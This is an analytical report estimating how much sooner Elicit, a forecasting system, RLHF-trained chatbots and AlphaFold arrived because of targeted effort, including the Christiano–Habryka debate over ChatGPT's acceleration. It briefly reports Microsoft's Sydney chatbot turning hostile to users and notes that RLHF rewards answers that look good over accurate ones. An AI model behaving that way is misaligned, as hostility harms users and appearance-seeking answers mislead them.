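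Cassi's system may have beaten the market price by the summer of 2026. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who submitted the displayed price would score 70.9 on market questions. Superforecasters, who also saw the price, beat that score by 4.7 points, and Cassi beat it by 5.7. Neither margin is statistically significant after correction for the 527 entries tested. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary for these two, because others had singled them out before the analysis, and without it both clearly beat the price. That argument holds for the superforecasters, but the institute had singled out Cassi because it topped the same leaderboard, so some of its margin may still be luck.

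If Cassi's margin is real, its lead is larger than the overall index suggests. Plain models would have made almost no progress in two years at improving on the market price, so dividing Cassi's lead by their rate of progress would give a huge number of months that means little. The lead would be better described as a specialist's improvement that plain models were not on course to make. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that the startup's agent also ranks ahead of the median superforecaster on ForecastBench, but doesn't separate the agent's contribution from the market's.

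This matters to a ministry because most of its questions have no market price. The institute's own plain models, which had neither the market price nor web search, scored about 51.5 on market questions, hardly better than always answering 50%. A specialised system that searches well could do far better, but a general model with web search could too. The institute scores models without prices on its baseline leaderboard, which it has told Dominus it plans to retire.

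## Elicit: a research assistant built before the large developers offered one

Elicit began at Ought, a small American non-profit that had earlier worked on forecasting software. Ought dropped that software after concluding that, for many questions, the hard part was the research behind the forecast. By December 2021 Ought had a tool that found scientific papers and summarised what they implied about a user's question. Google and OpenAI released their "deep research" products three years later. But specialist competitors released similar tools little more than a year after Elicit, so users probably got such a tool much less than three years sooner than they otherwise would have.

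### Why Ought started early, and who paid

Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher, founded Ought to use machine learning to help people think. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* records a first grant of $525,000 in May 2018. The funder considered the work important and neglected, and trusted the judgment of its technical adviser Paul Christiano, who sat on Ought's board and was also giving it money. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* lists two more grants, of $1 million and $1.6 million, which brought its total to $3.1 million. The investor Jaan Tallinn added $542,000, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021).

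Open Philanthropy was paying for research on factored cognition, not trying to bring forward a literature search tool. Factored cognition means splitting a hard question into pieces small enough to check one at a time. Ought gave the example of finding out whether a medical trial was double-blind. A program can check whether the participants knew who got the treatment, check separately whether the researchers knew, and then look for paragraphs that mention a placebo.

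At first Ought studied this method mainly with people. In 2019 more than 60 participants together worked over 150 hours a week on its experiments. When Ought tried having language models split up the questions, they reached only 30% accuracy on a standard set. The early grants therefore paid for work done before the models could support a tool.

In 2022 Ought explained why it didn't want to wait for others. Developers can reward a model for final results, or they can supervise each step of its reasoning. Questions about policy or the distant future often have no results to learn from, so Ought believed supervising the steps would make AI more useful for such questions. It also expected that whichever approach became established would be hard to replace, especially training on results. Ought meant Elicit to show that the step-by-step approach could compete.

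Ought had eight staff in April 2022 and ten that August. In September 2023 it sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, a company committed to a social purpose as well as to profit, and most of the staff moved there. When it announced the sale, Ought's board (2023) suggested that AI tools for answering hard questions should perhaps always be as good as the technology of the day allows. Cotton-Barratt, who later wrote for Forethought, was one of the three board members.

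### How the tool worked

Ought (2022) describes how Elicit worked that April. When a user typed in a question, the program dropped words like "the" and sent the rest to Semantic Scholar, a free index of papers, which returned up to 1,000 titles and abstracts. A small version of OpenAI's GPT-3 ranked these by relevance, and a version of Google's T5 model then refined the ranking. The eight highest-ranked papers went into a table, one per row.

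Ought trained the largest version of GPT-3 on about 2,000 examples to write a sentence on what each abstract implied about the user's question. Other versions of GPT-3 filled in columns such as the dose or the number of participants, and a much older kind of classifier picked out randomised trials. If the user starred some good papers, Elicit followed their references and looked up later papers that cited them. A chapter published by the OECD points out that researchers do the same thing by hand, but more slowly.

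Elicit added screening much later. Screening is the stage of a systematic review when someone decides whether each paper meets the criteria. According to UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia site, Elicit introduced its systematic-review feature in February 2025, when it could handle up to 500 papers.

Nearly every step that involved understanding text depended on models from OpenAI or Google. Ought supplied the order of the steps, the table and the training examples. OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) reports that training on these examples made Elicit's summaries 17% more accurate and 24% easier to understand than prompting alone. Even so, Ought told users to think of the output as 80 to 90% accurate.

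OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in mid-2020, about 18 months before it presented Elicit as one of its customers. This fits Forethought's claim that models can do a job months before anybody offers a tool for it. But if Elicit was only good enough with a customised model, which OpenAI began to offer later, the tool became feasible closer to the end of 2021 and the delay was shorter.

### When others caught up

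The size of Elicit's lead over general assistants depends heavily on the function.

| Function | Elicit | General assistants | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising an abstract | December 2021 | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 11 months |
| Finding sources and answering from them | December 2021 | February 2023 (Microsoft's new Bing) | 14 months |
| Searching for papers and putting their details in a table | April 2022 at the latest | December 2024 (Google), February 2025 (OpenAI) | 32 to 34 months |
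| Drafting a long report with citations | February 2025 | December 2024 (Google), February 2025 (OpenAI) | none |
| Screening hundreds of papers against set criteria | February 2025 | no clear date | unknown |

The first figure is a high estimate, because anyone with access to GPT-3 could already paste in an abstract and ask for a summary. The second is probably too low for scientists, since Bing searched the open web instead of an index of papers.

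Google's and OpenAI's deep research products plan a series of searches, read many web pages over several minutes and write a report with citations. They were the first general assistants to do most of a literature search without supervision, and Elicit offered tables of papers almost three years before them. But from late 2022 a patient user could have made a similar table with ChatGPT by pasting in papers one at a time, so part of Elicit's lead was only in convenience. Google offered long reports two months before Elicit released its review feature.

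Without Ought, however, researchers wouldn't have had to wait for Google. Tay (2022) presented Elicit's automatic tables in *The bleeding edge* to users of a Singapore university library as one of the newest research tools. A year later he named four other products that searched scholarly papers: SciSpace, Consensus, Zeta Alpha and an assistant from Scite. Some of the tools on his list were older than the new Bing.

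If those companies would have built much the same products anyway, Ought gave researchers this kind of tool at most about 14 months sooner, and perhaps only six. The gain was larger if the companies were copying Elicit. They may have been, because OpenAI had advertised Elicit to every developer who used GPT-3, but a search engine for papers is also an obvious product to build from a language model.

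### How accurate it is now

For years, the main figures on Elicit's accuracy came from the company itself. According to *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, Elicit had reported accuracy 13 to 26% higher than that of trained staff, and no full independent test existed. Independent results published in 2025 are much more mixed.

*Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* checked 90 extractions from 30 articles, and Elicit found all the relevant data in 80 of the 90. It was right about the study design every time, but it was fully right about the variable that mattered most to each review in only 22 of 30 cases.

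*Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* tested Elicit on a harder task, with 1,274 items from reviews about glaucoma. Elicit got 51% right and ChatPDF, a general program for asking questions about documents, got 60%. Elicit left more items blank, while ChatPDF gave slightly more wrong answers (15% against 12%). On this evidence, the specialised tool was no more accurate than a simple general one, though a cautious reviewer might prefer blanks to wrong answers. Both products have since moved to better models.

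Elicit does better at finding papers, at least on its own test. *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, 2026) used biomedical questions for which experts had already listed the relevant papers. Elicit's first 50 results included 60% of those papers, and the best of four web search services found 40%, even though Prasad restricted them to academic sources. A deep research product can run many searches in a row, so it might do better than the search service it uses.

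Sixty percent is also a low figure for anyone who needs every relevant study. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which collects research on such tools, reports a similar pattern in comparisons with completed reviews, where a higher share of what Elicit finds is relevant but it misses more. It also reports that Elicit's results have varied between repeats of the same search.

General models have arguably overtaken Elicit. Everything it did in 2021 is now ordinary, and any good assistant can summarise an abstract better than GPT-3 did. Elicit's defenders can answer that it is still ahead where mistakes have serious consequences. It links each claim to a sentence in the source, can screen tens of thousands of papers, and beat a strong general model by about eight points on the company's test of drug-development decisions.

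Both readings are partly right, but they describe different leads. Donors paid for the first, which other products had closed by 2023 or, on a generous view, early 2025. Elicit's current lead comes from features its company added later with investors' money. It is uncertain how much these features improve reliability, since careful users still check everything. For example, *Barriers and facilitators to initiating and adhering to harm reduction services*, a review about people who inject drugs, used Elicit to extract data, and one of three reviewers then checked every item.

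The company seems to expect that researchers will often work through other AI systems. *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) mentions a recently launched server that lets such systems use Elicit. If that becomes Elicit's main use, it will no longer compete with general assistants for the same job.

### What lasted

The users stayed, and their number grew quickly. About 1,500 people used Elicit each month in early 2022, and about 10,000 did that August. Elicit reported more than 200,000 monthly users when it raised $9 million in September 2023. It had more than 400,000 by early 2025, when it raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million. Elicit now claims over 5 million researchers on its website, but this looks like a running total, so it doesn't show whether monthly use kept growing after deep research tools arrived.

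Investors funded Elicit after donors did, the opposite of crowding out. But they invested during the rush into AI that followed ChatGPT, and might have backed a rival just as readily.

The table with one paper per row has also lasted and is still the core of the product. The training data is probably no longer useful, because Ought made its 2,000 examples for GPT-3, which OpenAI retired in January 2024, and newer models can do the task with far fewer examples or none. Elicit also never owned the papers it searches, so an advantage in data will more likely go to the publishers. *Elsevier LeapSpace Sets a New Standard for Research-Grade AI*, a press release from September 2026, announces that Elsevier's own assistant can draw on the full text of more than 23 million articles and books.

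Ought's influence on the large developers is harder to judge. They knew about Elicit, since OpenAI staff were among its users and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, invested in it. In 2022 Ought could also name researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who were interested in factored cognition. But in December 2021, the same month Ought advertised Elicit, OpenAI published WebGPT, a model that browsed the web and answered questions with citations. OpenAI had therefore begun its own work toward deep research before Elicit had many users.

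OpenAI also trained its deep research model by reinforcement learning on whole browsing tasks, which is much closer to rewarding results than to supervising each step. Ought had wanted to prevent rewarding results from becoming the standard approach. Ought may have made a useful product available a year sooner without changing how the larger developers built theirs.

### What a month of lead cost

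ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, which reproduces the charity's tax filings, shows total spending of $10.1 million up to February 2024. In the year to February 2023, Ought spent $3.1 million with about ten staff, roughly the $300,000 per person assumed in the earlier models. The cost of getting the tool a month sooner depends on which spending counts and on who would have built a similar one next.

| Spending counted | Months of lead | Cost per month |
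|---|---|---|
| Ought in the year to February 2022, when it built the literature tool: $1.6m | 14 | $0.1m |
| Ought from its founding to February 2023: $7.7m | 14 | $0.5m |
| Ought from its founding to mid-2022: about $5.5m | 6 | $0.9m |
| Ought to February 2024, plus the company's first $9m: $19.1m | 36 | $0.5m |

A reasonable central estimate is about $500,000 a month, with a range from $100,000 to $1 million. That is less than the $1.4 million in the invented field of ten researchers, even though Ought spent its first years on experiments with people. A funder who waited for GPT-3 could have skipped most of those experiments, but might not have found a team ready to use it.

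These figures count the whole cost against the tool and assign no value to the research on factored cognition. They also leave out what the staff would have done otherwise and any effect on competitors. However, Ought kept a stake in the company. Its size isn't public, but a tenth of a company valued at $100 million would be worth about as much as Ought ever spent. If the stake is that large and the shares keep their value, donors may have paid almost nothing on net for the lead.

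The estimate also gives every month equal weight, although Elicit's lead was clearest when few people used it. If Elicit averaged 6,000 monthly users from December 2021 to February 2023, donors paid about $90 per user per month. Users told Ought that the tool saved them one to two hours a week, which would mean donors paid $10 to $20 per hour saved. Someone who tried it once and left would have saved much less time.

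## Learning from human feedback: did safety researchers speed up what companies would have built?

Paul Christiano, who sat on Ought's board, probably influenced the large developers far more than Ought did. At OpenAI he led early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that helped turn language models into chatbots. Several people who developed it worried about the dangers of advanced AI, and critics have accused them of speeding up the industry. Estimates of the speed-up run from a few days to several years, partly because people are estimating different things.

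### How the method works

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding good results. In chess the reward can be a win, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so RLHF takes the reward from human judgments. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a score. In the usual version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

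1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)),

so a lead of one point means that people should choose A about 73% of the time. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that programs could learn from human feedback without taking much human time. They had non-experts compare short clips of programs playing Atari games and moving simulated robots. People had to judge less than 1% of what the programs did, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a new movement.

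### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to use the method on language straight away. He tried it in mid-2017 with an older kind of language model, but the results weren't promising enough to scale up. A team under Geoffrey Irving finished a version for newer models in 2019. Christiano then took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready, and Ryan Lowe led the effort to put it into products.

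That effort produced InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human comparisons of its answers, using requests that customers had sent to earlier versions. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post written soon afterwards, predicted that this would interest even people who cared only about capabilities.

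ChatGPT followed in November 2022. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, traces it mainly to WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing model. A member of the team described ChatGPT to him as WebGPT without the web. John Schulman, who led WebGPT, had presented it as safety work, arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest.

The wish to use human feedback also affected how fast the models grew. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's founders, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, one says RLHF was "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because smaller models weren't smart enough for it. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed this strategy inside OpenAI. Anyone estimating the safety researchers' effect therefore has to decide whether to count only the training method or the larger models too.

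### Christiano's estimate

*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), published two months after ChatGPT came out, defends that research. Christiano's "wild" guess was that all his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

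He thought companies would have managed without him. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and cruder methods could fix many of the obvious problems. As language models became more profitable, companies would have had more reason to improve them, and he expected that Schulman's team would have found RLHF or something equally good. If companies had never adopted RLHF, he thought the most likely reason would be that simpler methods worked just as well.

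He weighed this small acceleration against several benefits. Most machine-learning researchers he had talked to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they weren't interested in the harder problems that follow, such as supervising an AI whose work people can't easily check. A working method let researchers study real failures, and several proposals for those harder problems use the same components. But if most experts thought the method impractical, somebody had to show that it worked, and it isn't obvious that a company would have done so soon.

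The 2026 study *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* bears on one of these benefits, having capable models to study. It found that more capable models had often helped safety research, but that only 2.7% of papers depended on frontier models, rising to 7.3% among the most-cited quarter. Most safety research could apparently have been done with weaker models, although this doesn't show how much of it needed RLHF.

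One commenter objected that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference, good or bad. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters, and that this is the main kind of effect anything has in science and engineering. That seems right, but then both the harms and the benefits have to be compared with what companies would have done anyway. If the research brought safer training forward by a year, it probably also brought more profitable chatbots forward by about a year.

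### The argument over ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made the main case against Christiano in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He considered RLHF almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and thought ChatGPT had added the equivalent of $10 billion to investment in AI. He asked why, if RLHF was so obvious, no other company had built its own system for it since GPT-3, apart from Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI.

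Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was free and easy to use. Most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and he thought they would have found out by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 at the latest, three and a half months after ChatGPT. On this view, ChatGPT mostly brought investment forward by a few months, a much smaller effect than adding $10 billion of new investment.

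Three comparisons might show how much RLHF itself mattered, but none of them isolates it.

In late 2022 OpenAI offered one model trained on its highest-rated answers and a newer one trained with RLHF. Christiano saw only modest differences between them. But ordinary tests may miss the embarrassing answers that stop a company from releasing a chatbot, and OpenAI may have changed other things in the newer model.

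Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, came out in February 2023 and soon became hostile to some users. Habryka saw it as an example of a chatbot that was trained without RLHF and wasn't fit to sell. But his account of its training relied on an outsider's guess. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

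Ngo points to a small InstructGPT model that beat a model more than 100 times its size. He believes OpenAI had already trained the larger model on example answers, which would make the result strong evidence for RLHF. If the larger model was plain GPT-3, the result shows only that some kind of instruction training helps. Ngo also passes on a warning that the small model may have learned the tastes of the raters who judged it.

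Their disagreement about money was smaller than it first seemed. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%, which Christiano could accept. Christiano guessed that such an increase would bring powerful AI one or two weeks closer. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would speed up progress three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly into building general AI. That alone would raise Christiano's estimate to between three and ten weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much fiercer, and arrived at 8 to 16 weeks.

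### Why people who agree on the history disagree about the default path

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from asking different questions. In *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* (2025), an openly one-sided essay, Remmelt Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. This is compatible with Christiano's figure of a few days, which is an estimate of the effect of one researcher's work rather than a whole company's.

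| Who estimates | What they remove from history | What would arrive later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | Powerful AI | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | Powerful AI | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The investment ChatGPT attracted | Powerful AI | 8–16 weeks |
| Ellen | OpenAI | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years |

None of these is an estimate of how much sooner companies got RLHF. They probably got it much more than a few days sooner, because far fewer people worked on RLHF than on AI as a whole.

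An invented example shows how much the speedup depends on when others would have joined in. Suppose ten people take four years to get a method ready for products, and that speed rises with the square root of the number of people. Two people would need almost nine years, so the other eight appear to save about five. But suppose language models become good enough to sell after three years, and a company then adds twenty people. Even without the eight, the method would be ready after 4.8 years, so they saved less than ten months. Christiano makes a similar point when he says that RLHF would have been done later, when it mattered commercially.

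DeepMind's experience suggests that companies might have been slower to adopt RLHF without the original group. Habryka overlooked Sparrow, DeepMind's own RLHF-trained chatbot, which it published in September 2022. But Irving led that work, and he had come from OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later admitted that he had expected it to fail because the method seemed too easy. Because Irving was at DeepMind and former OpenAI staff were at Anthropic, we can't tell from either company what would have happened without the original group.

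Researchers at OpenAI may have told themselves that someone else would release a chatbot if they didn't. Ngo's main criticism is that this would most likely have been another group of safety researchers reasoning the same way. Each group could then be replaceable even though all of them together were not. A funder who supports several forecasting startups faces the same problem, because when it estimates what would be built without one grantee, it can't count what its other grantees would build.

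These arguments reflect different views of how technology develops. Christiano said that he gives more weight to fundamentals, while Habryka sees more room for chance. Christiano objected that if people credited ChatGPT, OpenAI, good chips and every other cause with an effect as large as the one Habryka claimed, the total would far exceed the actual variation in investment. He then corrected himself, because the effects of independent causes don't simply add up. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion up or down, since 100 × 10² = 100².

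Ngo also mentions a researcher known as Janus who, as Ngo understands it, knew that language models do better if they write out their reasoning first. Janus knew this more than a year before the technique became common, but didn't publicise it for fear of speeding up AI. Others found it anyway, as Christiano would expect. But publishing it might have brought it into common use up to a year sooner, so sharing an idea early can save a good deal of time even if others are bound to find it.

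It seems plausible that the early RLHF work brought usable chatbots forward by a few months to a year. Even with years of preparation, OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper about 21 months after opening GPT-3 to customers. In the meantime, though, a rival could have sold a chatbot trained only on good examples.

### How ChatGPT changed other companies' budgets

GPT-3 had already shown other developers what large language models could do. But according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which Ellen quotes, GPT-3 mostly persuaded researchers rather than company leaders. Jeff Dean urged Google to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later. Researchers at Meta asked for more resources and had to find their own. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large language models to their existing research without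 dropping other projects. DeepMind, however, did put more resources into large language models after GPT-3.

ChatGPT persuaded the people who controlled the budgets to invest. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. Hao reports that Chinese companies and investors began to spend heavily once they had evidence that they could earn their money back. This is Finnveden's indirect route, though here the demonstration was a product already in use.

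Hao concludes that only OpenAI could have started the boom in this way. Ngo, otherwise a severe critic of the company, disagrees because computing power kept getting cheaper and somebody else would eventually have built such models. Both could be partly right. Cheap computing made a similar product likely eventually, but Google and Meta's reluctance suggests that it could have taken another year or two.

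### Whether forecasters and research assistants are similar

In his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (2025), Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR AI argues that, without international regulation, safety techniques should be good enough that every company wants them, as with RLHF. Such techniques spread easily, but companies also have the most reason to invent them, so safety researchers will often bring them forward by only a short time. Ngo's series of essays warns that safety researchers are repeating past mistakes. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* counts work on automated alignment researchers among these mistakes, because it is so close to ordinary capabilities research.

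Some epistemic tools resemble RLHF in this respect. Customers already wanted literature searches and forecasts, and within months or a few years general developers had caught up with much of what Elicit and Cassi had built. A funder who backs one more tool of this kind should expect to speed up progress by months at most, unless the tool's success persuades a large company to start sooner.

Other tools are less likely to arrive through ordinary demand. A user can see at once that a chatbot has followed an instruction, but may wait years to learn whether a forecast was good. RLHF rewards answers that look good to the person judging them, which may not be the accurate ones. With targeted effort, a tool that corrects its users might arrive years sooner, but its release probably wouldn't start a rush of investment like the one that followed ChatGPT.

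Starting early didn't help Christiano with the methods he most wanted to work on next, in which AI systems debate each other or split up hard problems, much like Ought's factored cognition. He expected these methods to start working on fairly small models, but later decided that the models had to be about 100 times larger than he had thought. He found this the most convincing argument that his early work had little impact, since researchers could have waited for better models and spent the time on something else.

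## AlphaFold: public data, a public test and one concentrated team

The cases so far suggest that targeted effort can bring a tool forward by a few months to about a year. AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, probably arrived several years sooner than it otherwise would have. It relied on two older public investments, an archive of known structures and a regular blind test of predictions.

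### The problem, the archive and the test

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Reading the order of the amino acids is fairly easy, but finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold project, told Science Friday that it costs roughly $100,000 per protein. Biologists have therefore wanted for 50 years to calculate the shape from the sequence. They can't do this by trying every possibility, because there are far too many. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) cites a 1969 estimate that a typical protein could take about 10^300 different shapes.

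The methods that eventually worked compare related proteins from many species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one is often accompanied by a mutation in the other. A program can use these paired mutations to predict which parts of the chain lie close together, and then search for a shape that fits those predictions.

To learn this, it needs examples of known structures, which come from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters have been filling for more than 50 years. The archive held about 170,000 structures in 2020, which would have cost about $17 billion to determine at Jumper's figure per structure.

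The blind test is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded in 1994. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, but haven't published. Research groups receive the sequences and usually have three weeks to send in predictions. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results without knowing who made them.

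*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* explains that the main score averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide). For example, percentages of 30, 60, 80 and 90 give a score of 65. Random predictions score 20 to 30, a score of 50 usually means that the overall fold is right, and a prediction that scores about 90 is as good as an experimental result.

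CASP also saved time by exposing bad ideas. Moult says in The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that researchers would have stuck with some of them for years if the test hadn't shown clearly that they didn't work.

### From stagnation to 2020

For about ten years before 2012, scores on the hardest targets, proteins unlike any with a known structure, hardly rose. Then the methods based on paired mutations improved. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) report in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that for years only about 20% of predicted contacts were right. The best group reached 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018, when several groups using deep learning did about equally well.

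DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 and won on the hardest targets. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who competed in the same round, calculated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that AlphaFold had made about 1.8 times the usual recent gain, while the runner-up had made almost exactly the usual gain. The blogger automatic-ally, in *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (2018), reads his chart as a rise from 40 points to about 58.

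DeepMind built a completely different program for 2020. The first AlphaFold predicted distances between amino acids and then searched for a shape to match them. AlphaFold 2 is a single trained system that predicts the positions of the atoms from the related sequences and repeatedly corrects its own output. Its median score was 92.4 on all targets and 87 on the hardest. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) report in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that its predictions were competitive with experiments for about two thirds of the targets, and that other groups did better on only four.

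### How many years early

If a rise of 18 points was 1.8 times the usual gain, the usual gain was 10 points per two-year round, or 5 points a year. At that rate, the field would have needed 47 ÷ 5 = 9.4 years to go from 40 points at the end of 2016 to 87. AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in four years, 5.4 years earlier than this trend implies. This estimate changes greatly with the years used to calculate the trend.

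| Trend | Points per year | Reaches 87 in | AlphaFold 2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2016, including the flat decade | 1.4 | 2049 | 29 years |
| 2012–2016 | 5 | 2026 | 5.4 years |
| 2016–2018, including the first AlphaFold | 9 | 2022 | 1.2 years |

The longest trend is consistent with the Royal Society president's comment that the result had come decades before many people in the field would have predicted. The shortest includes DeepMind's own leap in 2018 as part of the default path, so it leaves out much of what the project gained. The middle one seems the fairest, but it rests on only three rounds, and the last 30 points may not have come as easily as the first. The comparison also uses a median for 2020 but averages for earlier years, which probably makes AlphaFold 2 look slightly better than it was.

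Expert opinion implies a similar or longer lead. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi recalls that in 2018 he expected typical scores between 70 and 90 by 2022, and scores above 90 on most targets only in the late 2020s, which would put AlphaFold 2 seven to nine years early. His published forecast in *AlphaFold at CASP13* (2019) was more optimistic. He thought an average of about 85 was conceivable in around five years if the trend including AlphaFold continued, though he saw no guarantee that it would.

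Rivals might also have sped up. AlQuraishi's group had worked for two years on networks that operate directly on atoms in three dimensions, an idea he thought AlphaFold 2 also used, but the computing these networks needed had slowed the group down. Cheaper chips would have helped, as would general advances in machine learning, since AlphaFold 2 used ideas from networks built for language. A lead of three to six years seems a reasonable guess, but two or eight years would not be surprising.

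Users benefited somewhat later. DeepMind announced its result in November 2020, released the code in mid-2021, and published predictions for nearly all catalogued proteins in July 2022.

### What the team cost and what it did differently

*Inside DeepMind's four-year mission to solve one of biology's greatest challenges* (Williams, 2020) describes a team of 20, mostly physicists and computer scientists. DeepMind has not published the project's budget. Twenty people for four years at $300,000 to $500,000 each per year would cost $24–40 million. Actual salary spending was probably lower, because the team likely started smaller. Spread over a lead of 5.4 years, the $24–40 million comes to about $0.4–0.6 million per month gained, close to the central estimate for Elicit.

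The final training was cheap. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that one training run took about 11 days on 128 cores (16 devices) of Google's own AI chips. At an assumed rent of $10 an hour per device, that is about $42,000. Earlier failed experiments probably cost far more, as did the predictions for CASP, which used 5 to 40 graphics processors for hours or days per protein.

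DeepMind's rivals could use the same archive, so its advantage didn't come from having more structures to learn from. TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50 year biology challenge* (2025) reports Jumper's claim that AlphaFold 2, when trained on 1% of the data, beat the first AlphaFold trained on all of it. AlQuraishi gives most of the credit to the people on the team, and then to how DeepMind organised them. They were experienced, had few administrative duties and worked towards one goal, and 18 of them shared first authorship of the CASP abstract. University researchers, by contrast, have to build individual reputations, and their students leave after a few years.

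The 2018 round shows how that can delay progress. Jinbo Xu's group predicted distances, which are more informative than contacts, but used simple software to turn them into shapes. Yang Zhang's group had sophisticated folding software but gave it only contacts. The two groups were competing and worked largely in secret. AlphaFold achieved an effect similar to combining their advances that same year. AlQuraishi thinks that without it, the field might not have seen them combined until 2020. By that estimate, the first AlphaFold arrived about two years ahead of when the field would otherwise have made similar progress.

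### What the followers' lag measures

David Baker's laboratory, which had come second in 2020, released RoseTTAFold about seven months after DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2's results. RoseTTAFold was nearly as accurate. OpenFold, an open version that other researchers could retrain, followed in 2022. AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024, and *OpenFold 3 Pushes Protein AI From Prediction to Design* (Voss, 2026) dates the open-source OpenFold3 to October 2025, 17 months later. The first AlphaFold's lead also lasted less than two years, because by 2020 other groups had passed its 2018 results and automatic servers roughly matched them.

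Seven months is therefore a fair estimate of how long DeepMind's system had no close rival, but a poor one of how long the world would have waited for such a system without DeepMind, because Baker's group knew two things that no one had known before.

AlQuraishi distinguishes scientific problems, where nobody knows whether a route to a solution exists, from engineering problems, where experts know roughly which pieces they need. He writes that before AlphaFold 2, solving protein structure prediction could have taken another year, decade or century. Once AlphaFold 2 had shown that a solution existed, much of the remaining work was engineering, and a laboratory could justify assigning its best people to it.

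The followers also knew roughly how the program worked. AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind's talk at the 2020 conference had almost no detail, but he could still list what he took to be the program's four main ideas. A competent group could tell from that list which approaches to explore.

Later CASP rounds also cannot show what would have happened without DeepMind. By 2022, the most successful entries all built on AlphaFold, according to Nature's *After AlphaFold*. Even the runners-up in 2020 had learned from DeepMind's 2018 entry.

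### Independent discovery

Another way to estimate the default path is to look at how often people make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by two or more people, such as Newton and Leibniz's calculus. The list shows that such repeats are common, but it can't show what share of discoveries would have come soon anyway, because nobody has a matching list of those made only once.

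The gaps vary from weeks to decades. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but most biologists ignored them until several others rediscovered them around 1900, so his lead of more than 30 years saved biology little time. Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 looks more like a real exception, since the closest earlier work was about 20 years old and lacked the central ideas. But apparent exceptions are hard to confirm, because once somebody publishes, rivals who were a year away usually stop or build on the published work, and historians may never hear of them.

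AlphaFold's ingredients look like ordinary cases of independent discovery. Xu published his method for predicting distances only weeks before the 2018 results, and he and DeepMind seem to have had the idea separately. AlQuraishi and another group each built a single trained program that predicted structure from sequence, and published within months of each other, but neither program was competitive. AlphaFold 2 was exceptional because it made all the pieces work together, and no known rival was close to doing that in 2020.

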